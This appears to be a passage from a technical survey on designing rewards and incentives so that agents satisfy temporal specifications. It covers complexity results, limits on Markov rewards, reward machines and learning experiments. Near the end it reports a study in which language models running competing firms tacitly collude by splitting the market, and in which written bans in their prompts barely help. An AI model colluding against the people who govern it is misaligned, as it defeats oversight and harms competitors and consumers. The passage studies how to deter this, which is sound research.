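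The lower bounds do not depend on this procedure. To prove NP-hardness for the worst equilibrium, Najib and Perelli use a game in which players either tour a graph together or quit. If anyone quits, two extra players each make a choice, and the designer pays one of them if the choices match and the other if they differ. One of the two could always gain by switching, so no equilibrium involves quitting. The only equilibria are tours that visit every point of the graph exactly once per round, and deciding whether a graph has such a tour is NP-hard. The payments in this proof and in the proof of coNP-hardness for the best equilibrium depend only on the current state, so both hardness results also apply to a designer restricted to state-based schemes.

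### Optima that finite machines cannot reach

Najib and Perelli use approximate values because an exact optimum may not exist among finite machines. The delivery designer, for example, can always do better by paying less often. Even the game without payments may have no worst equilibrium. In their second example, two players take turns staying in a room, and each threatens to stop for good if the other does. The designer's value is −1/4 if each stay lasts one step and −1/3 if it lasts two, and it keeps falling as the stays get longer.

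Sometimes a robot with unlimited memory can reach an optimum that one with finite memory can only approach. Suppose room g is worth 6, room b is worth 0, and the robot must visit b infinitely often. If it visits b every k steps, its mean payoff is $6 - 6/k$, which is below 6. If it visits b at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, its mean payoff is exactly 6, but tracking the ever longer gaps requires unlimited memory.

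In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic with Mean-Payoff Guarantees*, Najib (2026) proves a general version of this for groups of players who must enforce a temporal goal and a payoff threshold with the same strategy. Finite memory is enough for every threshold strictly below the optimum, but the memory required can grow in proportion to the threshold's denominator. In the example, a mean payoff of 5.99 requires gaps of 600 steps and 5.999 requires gaps of 6,000, so each further decimal place multiplies the memory by ten.

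Deciding whether a good machine exists can therefore be much easier than writing one down. To come within 0.001 of the limit, the delivery designer must reward only every 334th delivery, so the machine has to count to 334, although the binary search needed only a dozen questions.

### Players with logical or quantitative goals

When players put logical goals first, equal costs are enough for weak implementation, so Hyland and colleagues only have to check whether the cost-free game has an equilibrium that satisfies the specification. That problem is 2EXPTIME-complete, and Hyland states the same result for both kinds of tax in the 2026 thesis.

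Strong implementation is 2EXPTIME-hard for both state-based and history-dependent taxes, because when the specification is always true, the problem amounts to deciding whether the game has an equilibrium. In 2023 Hyland and colleagues had no matching upper bound for history-dependent taxes and conjectured that none exists. Their first reason was that equilibria may need infinite memory when players have both goals and costs, and the complexity of deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium was still unknown. Their second was that a tax that removes infinitely many bad equilibria may itself need infinite memory.

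Limiting the players' internal states makes the search finite but still large. In a game with two players and two actions each, a player has 1,024 possible machines with two internal states and 4,251,528 with three, so two players with three states each have about $1.8 \times 10^{13}$ combinations of strategies.

Hyland and colleagues (2024) allow taxes only in fixed increments, which avoids an infinite choice of taxes. Like Najib and Perelli, they turn the designer into a player, but theirs takes turns with the other players. They then write the design problem as a formula about strategies. The time needed to evaluate such a formula grows by one exponential each time the formula switches between "there is" and "for every".

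If one good equilibrium is enough, the formula has the form "there is a scheme and a combination of strategies such that, for every deviation, the deviating player does not gain." It switches once between "there is" and "for every", which leads to 2EXPTIME. If every equilibrium must be good, the formula becomes "there is a scheme such that, for every combination of strategies, either the designer's goal holds or there is a profitable deviation." The second switch leads to 3EXPTIME. For state-based schemes, the algorithm can guess the scheme first, which removes a switch and brings the problem back to 2EXPTIME.

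These bounds don't show that memory makes the problem harder, because the lower bound for history-dependent schemes is also 2EXPTIME. The "every equilibrium" problem is slightly weaker than strong implementation, because a scheme that leaves the game with no equilibrium still counts as a solution.

### From worst cases to practical ones

A hardness result means that some inputs are difficult, but many useful cases are not. Suppose one player maximises mean payoff and must avoid certain states. For a state-based scheme, a computer can search the arena's graph for a loop that the player can reach from the start but not after a violation, which takes time proportional to the graph's size. For a history-dependent scheme, the computer only has to check that the player can avoid the forbidden states forever.

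The running time also depends on which part of the input is large. Hyland and colleagues point out that their doubly exponential running time for state-based schemes comes from the length of the goals, which are short in most applications. The size of the tax increments matters too, but the designer chooses it. In the river example, taxes between 0 and 1 in steps of 0.2 give 36 combinations for the two firms, while steps of 0.01 give 10,201. Hyland and colleagues expect that with short goals, history-dependent schemes may not take much longer to compute than state-based ones. This is plausible, but they report no running times.

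Short formulas do not help if the arena is huge. Ten robots that can each stand in 20 places have about $10^{13}$ joint positions, so even an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the number of states would be too slow without a more compact description of the game.

For GR(1) specifications, Gutierrez and colleagues expect the lower complexity to allow more efficient implementations. Najib gives a related result for groups that enforce such a specification together with payoff thresholds. If the number of thresholds is fixed and strategies have finite memory, the running time is polynomial in the rewards' numeric values, though not in their number of digits. Such an algorithm can be practical when rewards are small whole numbers.

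A designer can also propose a machine and have the computer verify it instead of searching through schemes. In the mean-payoff model, the computer builds the product of the arena and the machine, then runs the strong implementation check with a budget of 0. If the machine already records violations, the specification to check is just "infinitely often clean".

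## What theorems about a single decision-maker say about rewards without memory

Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward, has its own literature on what rewards can express. Its standard model is the Markov decision process, in which one agent moves through a finite set of states, and the current state and action determine the probability of each next state. Researchers call the agent's strategy a policy, and they call a reward "Markov" if it depends only on the latest state and action, so "Markov reward" and "state-based reward" mean the same thing.

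In a decision process, transitions can be random, so a policy satisfies a specification with some probability. The designer also writes the whole reward instead of adding to an existing one, but this matters little when the budget is unlimited, because bonuses and taxes can offset the original rewards. A one-player arena is a decision process in which every probability is 0 or 1, so any impossibility proof that uses only such probabilities also applies to games.

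### Rewards for histories

In *Rewarding Behaviors* (1996), Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove pointed out that designers often want to reward an agent for what it has done over time, such as responding to a request. They attached rewards to formulas in a temporal logic about the past and gave an algorithm that turns a process with such rewards into an ordinary one with more states and a Markov reward.

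The translation is possible because one can update the truth value of a formula about the past at each step. "b has never been true" holds now if b is false now and the formula held one step ago. Tracking this takes one extra bit per state, so the two-room game grows to four states, the same four as in its product with a reward machine. "A request came within the last three steps" needs five values, because the state must record whether the last request came now, one, two or three steps ago, or earlier than that. An automatic translation is useful because working out such records by hand is laborious.

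### Sets of policies that no Markov reward singles out

Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, asked which tasks a designer can convey through a Markov reward at all. They considered three kinds of task:

- a set of acceptable policies
- a partial ordering of policies, for example into great, good and bad ones
- a partial ordering of trajectories of a fixed length, which can say that reaching a goal safely within thirty steps is better than not reaching it.

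The policies here are deterministic and memoryless. A reward expresses a set of acceptable policies if all of them earn the highest possible discounted total from the starting state and every other policy earns less. For each kind of task, Abel and colleagues proved that some process and task have no suitable Markov reward.

Their most instructive example has two states and two actions, and the agent must take a different action in each state. Write $\pi_{12}$ for the policy that takes action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second, and so on. The acceptable set is $\{\pi_{12}, \pi_{21}\}$. Suppose that either action always takes the agent to the other state. The payoff is then a sum of two parts, one for each state, and each part depends only on the action taken there. Adding up the parts gives

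$$V(\pi_{12}) + V(\pi_{21}) = V(\pi_{11}) + V(\pi_{22}).$$

If both policies on the left earn the maximum, both on the right must too, so no Markov reward can make exactly the two acceptable policies optimal.

Strong implementation is still possible. A designer who only wants the agent to use different actions in the two states can reward action 1 in the first state and action 2 in the second. The only optimal policy is then $\pi_{12}$, which is acceptable. Abel and colleagues' condition is stricter because it also requires $\pi_{21}$ to be optimal, so their theorem is about whether a reward can leave the agent free to choose any acceptable policy.

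They also define a weaker condition, under which acceptable policies may earn different amounts as long as each earns more than every unacceptable one. Rewards can meet this condition for the acceptable set $\{\pi_{11}, \pi_{12}, \pi_{21}\}$, even though making all three policies optimal would make $\pi_{22}$ optimal as well. If action 1 earns a reward of 1 in both states and action 2 earns 0, then with γ = 0.9 the three policies earn 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and $\pi_{22}$ earns 0. The weaker condition does not help with $\{\pi_{12}, \pi_{21}\}$, because the values of these two policies have the same sum as those of $\pi_{11}$ and $\pi_{22}$, so they cannot both be larger than both of the others.

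Some of the failures are less serious because they concern only states the agent never reaches. Two policies that differ only in such states always get the same reward, so no reward function can make one acceptable and the other not. In one of Abel and colleagues' examples, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, but it may choose which. If the robot never slips and starts away from the walls, a Markov reward can produce exactly this behaviour. The reward is 1 for any move from the starting square, 1 for moving right on the squares to the right of the start, 1 for moving up on the squares above it, and likewise for left and down. The task is inexpressible in that case only because the acceptable set also specifies what the robot would do on squares it never visits.

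In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) restate the theorem informally as the claim that every finite process has an inexpressible set of policies. This is too strong, because in a process with one state the designer can express any set by assigning a reward of 1 to the acceptable actions and 0 to the others.

### A polynomial-time test

A polynomial-time algorithm can find a suitable Markov reward for a given process and task, or establish that none exists. The algorithm uses the fact that a fixed policy's payoff is linear in the rewards. To compute the payoff, multiply each state's reward by the expected number of visits to that state, with later visits discounted, and add the results.

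Given a set of acceptable policies, the algorithm by Abel and colleagues first lists the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. It then uses a linear program to find the rewards that maximize a margin ε, where all acceptable policies must earn the same amount and every fringe policy must earn at least ε less. A suitable reward exists if and only if the largest ε is positive. For $\{\pi_{12}, \pi_{21}\}$, the fringe is $\{\pi_{11}, \pi_{22}\}$, and the equation above implies that ε is at most 0.

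With four states and three actions there are 81 policies, but each acceptable policy adds at most eight to the fringe. The running time is polynomial in the length of the list of acceptable policies, but a short temporal formula may correspond to a very long list, since 20 states and two actions already give more than a million policies. The problem becomes NP-hard if the designer can use only finitely many reward values.

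Abel and colleagues ran the test on 200 random sets of policies for each of many small processes. In nearly every setting, some sets were inexpressible, and the share of expressible sets fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also proved that a task can be expressible in each of two environments even when no single reward expresses it in both.

### Rankings, risk and what the agent could have done

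Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, treat a task as a complete ranking of all policies. They do so because learning programs rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the reward must also rank the imperfect ones correctly. If the task were only to follow one deterministic memoryless policy, a Markov reward would always be enough. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, give an example that assigns +1 to each action the policy prescribes and −1 to any other.

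Under this definition, a Markov reward can combine several objectives only as a weighted sum. Except in degenerate cases, it cannot express a rule that puts safety first and uses deliveries only to break ties, or a ranking by the worst of several scores. It also cannot express the usual forms of risk aversion when γ is at least 0.5. An agent that prefers a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing may need to know how much it has already collected before deciding whether to gamble, and a Markov reward does not include that total.

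In a third class of tasks, which Skalse and Abate call modal, the score depends on what the agent could have done. Their example is "you should always be able to return to the start state". In the two-room game, staying in b satisfies this instruction if the doors stay open and violates it if b's door locks. A designer who knows whether the door locks can write a suitable reward, but no single Markov reward ranks all policies correctly in both versions of the game.

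A reward machine would not help either, because the run g, b, b, b, … is possible in both arenas, and a machine that reads only the run must give it the same reward in both. The designer can still guarantee that the robot obeys the instruction by keeping it out of b altogether, but this is unnecessarily strict when the doors stay open.

### Unknown probabilities and discounted rewards

A designer often knows the states and actions but not the transition probabilities. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, asked whether such a designer can translate a specification into a reward that depends on the states, the actions and the facts that hold in each state. The translation succeeds only if, whatever the probabilities, every policy that maximises the reward also maximises the probability of satisfying the specification.

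For discounted rewards, Alur and colleagues proved that no such translation exists for "eventually b" or "never b". The proof covers all history-dependent rewards, including reward machines. They give a four-state example for "eventually b" and note that the argument adapts easily to safety.

Suppose a robot must choose between two corridors. At the entrance to the left corridor, it falls into the forbidden room b with probability 0.1, but if it gets past the entrance it is safe forever. The right corridor has a safe entrance, but at each later step the robot falls into b with probability 0.001. Going left satisfies the safety specification "never b" with probability 0.9, while going right satisfies it with probability 0 because the robot is certain to fall eventually.

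The designer uses a reward machine that pays 1 per step until the robot enters b and nothing afterwards. With γ = 0.9, the payoffs from the first step in the corridor onwards are

$$\text{left: } 0.9 \times \frac{0.9}{1-0.9} = 8.1, \qquad \text{right: } \frac{0.9}{1 - 0.9\times 0.999} \approx 8.92.$$

The robot therefore goes right. Adding a fine of 100 for entering b strengthens its preference for going right. The expected discounted fine is 9 on the left, where any fall happens immediately, but only about 0.8 on the right, where a fall usually comes much later. With the fine, the total is −0.9 for going left and 8.1 for going right.

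The robot would go left if it were more patient, with γ above about 0.991. If the risk in the right corridor were one in a million per step, γ would have to be above 0.99999. Alur and colleagues describe several published translations with this limitation. They are correct if the discount factor is large enough, but how large it must be depends on the unknown probabilities.

No other discounted scheme avoids the problem. If the right corridor is perfectly safe and the left one leads straight to b, the scheme must give going right a higher payoff by some fixed amount. If the right corridor instead carries a tiny risk at every step and the left one offers a tiny chance of permanent safety, the discounted payoffs hardly change. The robot therefore still goes right, even though only the left corridor now offers any chance of satisfying the specification.

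This argument applies only when no policy is certain to be safe. If some policy is certain to be safe, a reward of 1 per step until the first violation works for every discount factor, because only policies that are certain to be safe earn the full amount. This exception does not extend to "eventually b". In Alur and colleagues' example, one policy is certain to reach b but may take very long, and the discounted reward can be higher for another policy that reaches b quickly or not at all.

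### Average rewards and the value of a machine

With average rewards, a reward machine solves both problems. For "never b", it gives a reward of 1 per step until the first visit to b and 0 from then on. The expected long-run average equals the probability of never entering b, which is 0.9 for the left corridor and 0 for the right. For "eventually b", the machine gives 0 before the first visit and 1 afterwards.

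"Infinitely often b" is harder to capture with a Markov reward. Suppose the robot can choose between a corridor where it visits b about once in a million steps and a gamble that puts it in b for good with probability 0.9 and otherwise in a dead end. The corridor is better because it satisfies the specification with certainty. If the corridor never led to b, the gamble would be better. Under a Markov reward, the corridor's average is nearly the same in both cases, so it cannot always be above the gamble's average when the corridor leads to b and below it when it doesn't.

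Alur and colleagues proved that no single reward machine that reads only labels, the basic facts true in each state, works for this specification in every process. Such a machine would have to keep giving reward during arbitrarily long gaps between visits to b, but give none after the last visit. They left open whether a machine built for a particular set of states and actions could work.

*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* (Le, Wagner and colleagues, 2024) proves that it can for every ω-regular specification, a somewhat larger class that includes all of linear temporal logic. The paper's machine records every transition that has occurred. Once the robot has gone from the corridor to b and back, the record is evidence that the same routine will lead to b again, and the machine gives a reward of 1 at every step as long as the robot keeps to that routine. This record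 can make the machine exponentially large, since even twenty possible transitions have about a million subsets. If the designer knows which transitions are possible, but not their probabilities, a machine about as large as the specification's automaton is enough.

The table shows when a reward chosen without knowing the probabilities can guarantee that every optimal policy maximises the probability of satisfying the specification.

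| Specification | Discounted, with or without memory | Average, no memory | Average, one label-reading machine for all processes | Average, machine built for the given states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually b | no | no | yes | yes |
| Never b | no | no | yes | yes |
| Infinitely often b | no | no | no | yes |

Averaging memoryless rewards fails for some specifications even when the designer knows every probability. Le and colleagues give the example of a car that must visit a petrol station exactly once. A run with one visit and a run with none both end in the same loop, so their long-run average rewards are equal. The example is deterministic, so it is also a one-player game in which state-based rewards cannot strongly implement the specification.

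*On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a similar example, a ranking of policies that discounted Markov rewards can produce and average rewards cannot. The policies differ only in actions they take at most once. Abel and Ho list average reward as more expressive than the Markov reward of ordinary reinforcement learning, but this example shows that it cannot express everything that discounted Markov rewards can.

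### Specifications that no learner can be sure of

Even with a correct translation, an agent that has to learn the probabilities from experience may have no way to determine when it has enough samples. A "probably approximately correct" algorithm gives the agent a nearly optimal policy with high probability after a number of samples that depends only on the size of the process and the required accuracy. Such algorithms exist for discounted rewards.

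*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) proved that a temporal specification allows such a guarantee if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Never b in the first thousand steps" meets this condition, but "never b", "eventually b" and "infinitely often b" do not. Alur and colleagues independently proved the negative result for safety specifications in the same year.

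The proof uses two processes that look alike. In both, the agent can press either of two buttons, and usually nothing happens. With probability p, one button sends it to a good state for ever and the other sends it to a bad one. The agent does not know which is which, and until a button has had an effect it can only guess. To choose correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, it needs at least

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

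samples. For δ = 0.1, this is about 1,600 when p is one in a thousand and 1.6 million when p is one in a million. Since the agent does not know p, no number fixed in advance is always enough. A known lower limit on the probabilities would restore the guarantee.

A weaker kind of learning is still possible. Le and colleagues describe an algorithm that solves a series of discounted problems with discount factors approaching 1. They prove that from some point on all its policies are optimal, although the agent cannot tell when it has reached that point.

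### Several players

The impossibility results for one agent also apply to games, since a one-player game is a special case. The positive results carry over only partly. If the designer offsets the players' original rewards and gives every player the output of the averaging machine for "never b", all players have the same payoff, the probability of never entering b. A joint strategy that maximises this probability is a Nash equilibrium, because no player can increase it by deviating.

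Other equilibria may be much worse. For example, in the game where two players stay in g only if both press x, both players always pressing y remains an equilibrium. The linear program for Markov rewards does not address this problem because it compares a single agent's policies, not how players respond to one another.

### Whether a richer state is enough

Many reinforcement learning researchers would object that these failures come from a poor choice of state. They often appeal to the reward hypothesis, the computer scientist Richard Sutton's idea that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a reward signal. On this view, if a reward depends on a fact about the past, the designer should include that fact in the state.

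Every reward is trivially Markov if the state contains the entire history. But the number of histories doubles with each step in the two-room game, and a robot that treats each new history as a new state never returns to an earlier state. It is therefore more useful to ask how much of the history the state must contain.

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out the conditions a goal must meet for a Markov reward to express it. They describe a goal as a preference between probability distributions over finite histories. If the preference satisfies the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms of expected utility theory, some utility function u over histories represents it. The designer can then set the reward at each step to the change in u, so that the rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. Computing this reward may require a complete memory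 of the past.

For a Markov reward, the preference must also satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. All five hold exactly when there are a reward r and a discount factor γ, both depending only on the current step t, such that

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

for every history h, where $t \cdot h$ is the history that begins with t and continues with h. The discount factor may take any value from 0 to 1 and may differ from step to step.

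"Never b" passes this test. Let u be 0 for a history without b and −1 for any other. The equation holds if a step in g has reward 0 and discount factor 1, and a step in b has reward −1 and discount factor 0. In the corridor example, the expected total for going left is −0.1, and the expected total for going right falls below that after 106 risky steps. Bowling and colleagues rank policies by which total is eventually higher, so going left correctly ranks above going right.

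This does not contradict the earlier impossibility results, because they concern different payoffs. A single step can change a total but not a long-run average, and Alur and colleagues assume discount factors strictly between 0 and 1. The varying discount factor also acts as memory, because the product of all past factors is 1 until the first visit to b and 0 afterwards. A two-state reward machine stores the same information. If players care about their mean payoff, the designer cannot make them add up rewards this way instead.

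The hub specification fails the test. Neither "hub, east" nor "hub, west" violates the specification, so both histories have utility 0. Adding an eastward trip at the beginning makes the first a violation but not the second, yet the equation gives both the same new utility. If the state also records the last exit, each step alone shows whether it repeats an exit, and the equation holds. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure of $\{\pi_{12}, \pi_{21}\}$ to the same axiom and cite later work by Abel and others that resolves it by constructing a richer state.

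The objection is therefore correct for these specifications once the state contains the relevant part of the history, which a reward machine supplies. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as keeping enough memory to make a history-dependent reward Markov again. The paper also lets the machine's outputs be random, because fixed numbers cannot represent noisy rewards such as the price of ore whose purity varies.

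The agent must also be able to use the record. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) notes that adding the machine's exact state to the agent's observations makes the environment Markov. An agent that cannot see that state has to remember the relevant events itself, as the hub robot must to alternate between the exits.

A richer state does not remove every limit. With γ = 0.9, the robot in the corridor example still goes right, even though the machine already records whether it has entered b, and every other fixed discount factor below 1 fails for some probabilities. A record of past events also cannot show whether an untried door would have opened. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that using a Markov reward means accepting all five axioms, including the one that requires every pair of outcomes to be comparable.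 A designer who regards two goals as incomparable therefore cannot express that in a single reward, whatever the state contains.

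## Experiments with learning agents

A theorem about optimal strategies applies only to agents that find an optimal strategy. Agents that learn by trial and error often don't, because training is limited and the first rewards may be hard to find. Experiments can show whether an agent trained on a given reward follows the specification.

### Reward machines in reinforcement learning

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues introduced reward machines to reinforcement learning in 2018. Their longer paper, *Reward Machines*, tests them in an office laid out as a grid. In one task, the agent must fetch coffee and take it to an office without stepping on any decoration, which would break it. The machine has two working states, one before the agent has the coffee and one after. It gives a reward of 1 on delivery, and breaking a decoration ends the episode with no reward.

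Over 60 trials on four such tasks, learners that used the machine's structure found good policies much sooner than ordinary Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action in each state from experience. The most reliable of them updates its estimates for every machine state after every step, so an agent that wanders into the office without coffee still learns the way there. Because every learner received the machine's reward and could see its state, the experiment shows how fast agents learn from a reward machine, but doesn't test whether a memoryless reward would have done worse.

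Ending the episode after a violation avoids a problem with permanent punishment. The learners in the office take a random action one time in ten. In the two-room game, a robot that explored at this rate would enter b by accident about once in 20 steps. If the first visit permanently ended the bonus and training continued, the robot would learn to settle in b, like the robot that sometimes slips. A new episode clears the record of the visit, so the robot can try again.

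The loss of future reward also deters only an agent that expects some. Before its first delivery, the office agent has never received any reward, so it doesn't expect to lose any by breaking a decoration. The experiment avoids this problem by setting every initial estimate to 2, more than the agent can ever earn. The first broken decoration then immediately lowers the estimate for that move.

### What the agent sees and what it earns

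A reward machine changes a learning agent's reward and, if the agent can observe the machine's internal state, also gives it a memory. The hub robot, which must never take the same exit twice in a row and is not allowed to wait, needs both the changed reward and the memory.

| Reward for each trip | What the robot observes | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for both exits | The current room | No reason to alternate, and no reliable way to |
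| Equal for both exits | The room and the last exit | Able to alternate, but no reason to |
| 1 until the first repeat, then 0 | The current room | Two trips on average before the first repeat |
| 1 until the first repeat, then 0 | The room and the machine's state | Alternates forever |

In the third row, the robot can do no better than choose between the two exits with equal probability at each visit. The first trip is always allowed, and each later trip repeats the previous exit with probability 1/2.

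"Never b" is different because a robot can stay in g without memory, so only the reward matters, at least until the robot breaks the rule. To measure the effect of memory in the reward, an experimenter therefore has to keep the agent's observations the same and compare a machine's reward with a state-based one. None of the experiments below does exactly this, though some come closer than others.

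### Penalties for breaking an unstated norm

One experiment in *NormGym* (2026) compares learning with and without penalties while keeping the observations the same. An agent has to complete a task while following a norm that it must infer, partly from public signals that someone has been sanctioned. It receives a reward of 10 for each advance towards its goal and loses 0.1 per step. In the penalty condition, it also loses 20 for violating the norm and 5 for a collision. The experiment uses two neural-network versions of Q-learning that differ in the type of network.

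| Network and condition | Completed the task | Completed it and kept to the norm |
|---|---|---|
| First network, no penalties | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| First network, penalties | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| Second network, no penalties | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| Second network, penalties | 16.0% | 12.7% |

These results are for layouts the agents had seen in training. Of the episodes where an agent finished its task, the share that also respected the norm rose from under 10% to between 75% and 80%. But the agents now rarely finished. *NormGym* notes that this is consistent with agents waiting to avoid penalties for violations.

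The rewards make waiting sensible for an agent that hasn't understood the norm. If more than half of its advances would violate the norm, each one loses more on average than the 10 it brings in, while 200 steps of waiting cost only as much as one violation. This resembles the hub robot that is allowed to wait and so never leaves the hub. The penalty does deter violations, but it does not teach the agent which actions are safe. (The experiment removed the collision penalty at the same time, so some of the waiting may be due to that.)

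*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) argues against putting the penalty into the reward, because a high enough reward could outweigh it. Its proposed agent estimates future reward and future violations separately, and first narrows its choice to the actions with the fewest expected violations. It also counts distant violations in full, so in the two-corridor example it would avoid the corridor where a robot is certain to fall eventually.

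Rewards are less likely to outweigh the penalty if they have a known upper limit, since the designer can then set a larger penalty. Discounting remains a problem for any fixed penalty because it shrinks the penalty for distant violations.

### Forbidden regions for simulated robots

In *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning*, Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi (2025) tested a two-estimate method like this on three simulated robots: a point that moves in a plane, a quadcopter and a four-legged "ant". The forbidden regions exist only in the specification, so the robots can physically pass through them. The researchers trained each method five times for 5 million steps and tested every policy in 16 episodes of 1,000 steps.

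The method translates the specification into an automaton and gives the robot the automaton's state and current goals. The robot uses two estimates, one of future reward and one of the worst safety value it will ever reach. It takes the action with the highest predicted reward among those it predicts to be safe.

The first comparison method uses a reward machine with extra rewards for progress, and ends the episode when the robot violates the specification. The second trains a separate policy for each goal and gives a penalty of 1,000 for every step in a forbidden region. The table gives success rates averaged over the three robots.

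| Task | Two estimates | Reward machine, episode ends | Penalty of 1,000 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two goals in order | 94% | 0.4% | 96% |
| Two goals in any order | 97% | 21% | 90% |
| One goal, one forbidden region | 93% | 3% | 8% |
| Region forbidden only until the first goal | 82% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Endless loop, one forbidden region | 74% | 0% | 0% |

An automaton with three states ("on the way", "arrived" and "violated") is enough for the third task, and one with four is enough for the next. The returns differ as much as the success rates. With one goal and one forbidden region, the robots using two estimates spent an average of 684 to 859 of the 1,000 steps near the goal, depending on the robot. With the penalty they spent at most 38 steps there, and with the reward machine at most 4.

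Reward machines (third column) rarely reached two goals even when nothing was forbidden, so their failures on the other tasks may have little to do with safety. The penalty method's results are more informative because it did well until the specification included a forbidden region. Manganaris and colleagues conclude that neither ending the episode nor the penalty reliably keeps robots out. However, a robot fails a test episode by entering the region or by not reaching its goal, and the success rate does not distinguish between the two.

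In theory, a large state-based penalty is enough to keep a discounting robot out of the region when the robot can avoid it. These failures therefore probably come from the learning, and they don't confirm the impossibility results.

A further test supports this. Replacing the prediction of the worst safety value with a discounted sum of violations cut success on tasks with a forbidden region from 75% to 5%, even with the best of four limits on the sum. The paper argues that a network learns the answer to a yes-or-no question, whether a run ever becomes unsafe, more easily than it learns a long sum.

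This method changes how the robot chooses by building in a rule that puts safety first. A designer of incentives for self-interested players could not simply copy it, because the designer can only change what the players earn from their choices.

### Machines learned from unreliable data

Writing a reward machine by hand takes work, and several groups have tried to automate it. *ARM-FM* (2025) uses large pretrained models to write the machine from a task description in ordinary language. It also gives the agent a numerical encoding of the machine's current state, so the agent gains both a new reward and a memory.

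Other methods infer the reward machine from the agent's experience. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, study the case where sensors sometimes misreport events. Their agent keeps a probability for each reward machine state instead of assuming that it knows the state. In a worked example, the agent steps onto the coffee machine and its sensor reports coffee. The agent's probability that it has the coffee rises from almost 0 to about 65%, with the rest on "no coffee yet".

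The agent observes these probabilities. Its reward at each step is the increase in the probability that it has succeeded, minus the increase in the probability that it has failed for good. At the end of an episode, it compares the probabilities with what happened. If the average error becomes too large, it infers a new machine and relearns its policy from scratch.

The tests use the office grid, with three tasks on five sets of ten random maps, and a tank of moving coloured balls that the agent must touch in a given order, with five random seeds. The machine for the coffee task has four states, including one for failure. The other contestants were:

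- a learner with a correct machine written by hand
- a learner that infers a machine but trusts every sensor reading
- a neural network with its own memory and no machine

Parac and colleagues found that their agent, which learns its machine, did about as well as agents given handwritten machines and better than the network with its own memory. The comparison with handwritten machines is the most useful for a designer, because both kinds of agent observe probabilities over machine states and differ mainly in whether the machine is given or learned.

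A learned machine may still be wrong in ways that matter for safety. The inference method searches for the machine with the lowest score, which is the length of its rules plus a penalty for each recorded episode it fails to explain. Suppose a rare kind of violation appears only in one doubtful episode with a penalty of 2, and covering it would lengthen the rules by 3. The method then leaves the violation out, and the agent can commit it without losing reward.

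False violations build up over time because the "violated" state is permanent, so its probability can only rise. If the sensors leave a one in 10,000 chance of a violation at every step, that probability reaches 9.5% after 1,000 steps and 50% after about 6,900, even if the agent has done nothing wrong. The method ends an episode once the combined probability of the success and failure states reaches 50%. This buildup may be harmless in short episodes, but a record meant to last indefinitely would need better sensors or some way to correct mistakes.

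Noise in the rewards causes a separate difficulty. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, an agent earns 1 for bringing gold to market and 1.1 for platinum. If prices fluctuate by more than 0.1, the reward from a single sale is no longer enough to tell which metal the agent sold.

### Language-model firms under a sanction machine

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, applied a history-dependent scheme to language models without training them. Each of two models runs a firm and decides every round how much of two products to make. The products' prices fall as total output rises. Earlier work had found that such firms often divide the market, each specialising in one product and facing little competition there. The designer wants to prevent this.

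The sanction scheme has five states for each firm: active, warned, fined, suspended and rehabilitated. A program checks the public record of quantities and market shares for signs of collusion. If a firm keeps showing these signs, it moves from a warning to fines of 35%, 75% and then 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum of $200. A firm earns a credit towards a lower fine after two rounds of improvement. The scheme would have far more than five states if written out as a reward machine, because it also records the level of the fine, the credits and several timers.

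The study used three models from 2025 in six pairings, with 90 runs per condition. It graded collusion from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) by comparing specialisation and market concentration with their levels in the competitive equilibrium.

| | No rules | Written ban in the prompt | Sanction scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
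| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The mean grade fell in all six pairings under the sanction scheme. The written ban made little difference on average, and for two firms run by GPT-5 Mini the grade was higher with the ban than with no rules.

These results are good evidence that the full scheme reduces collusion, but they do not show how much of the reduction comes from making fines depend on history. Every round, each firm receives a notice with its status, its past fines and advice on how to recover, so the scheme changes the models' information as well as their payoffs. The poor results of the written ban suggest that a general instruction has little effect by itself. Testing notices without fines, or fines without notices, would separate the effects more clearly.

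The comparison also omits a memoryless fine. The designer could take a fixed share of profit in any round in which one firm dominates a product, regardless of earlier rounds. Such a fine might work nearly as well, since the current round's market shares show whether a firm dominates.

The scheme also falls well short of guaranteeing a safety specification such as "never show signs of collusion". It took action at least once in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions in total. Its punishments are temporary by design, which gives a firm a reason to return to competition but does not rule out further violations.

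### Designers who adapt their incentives

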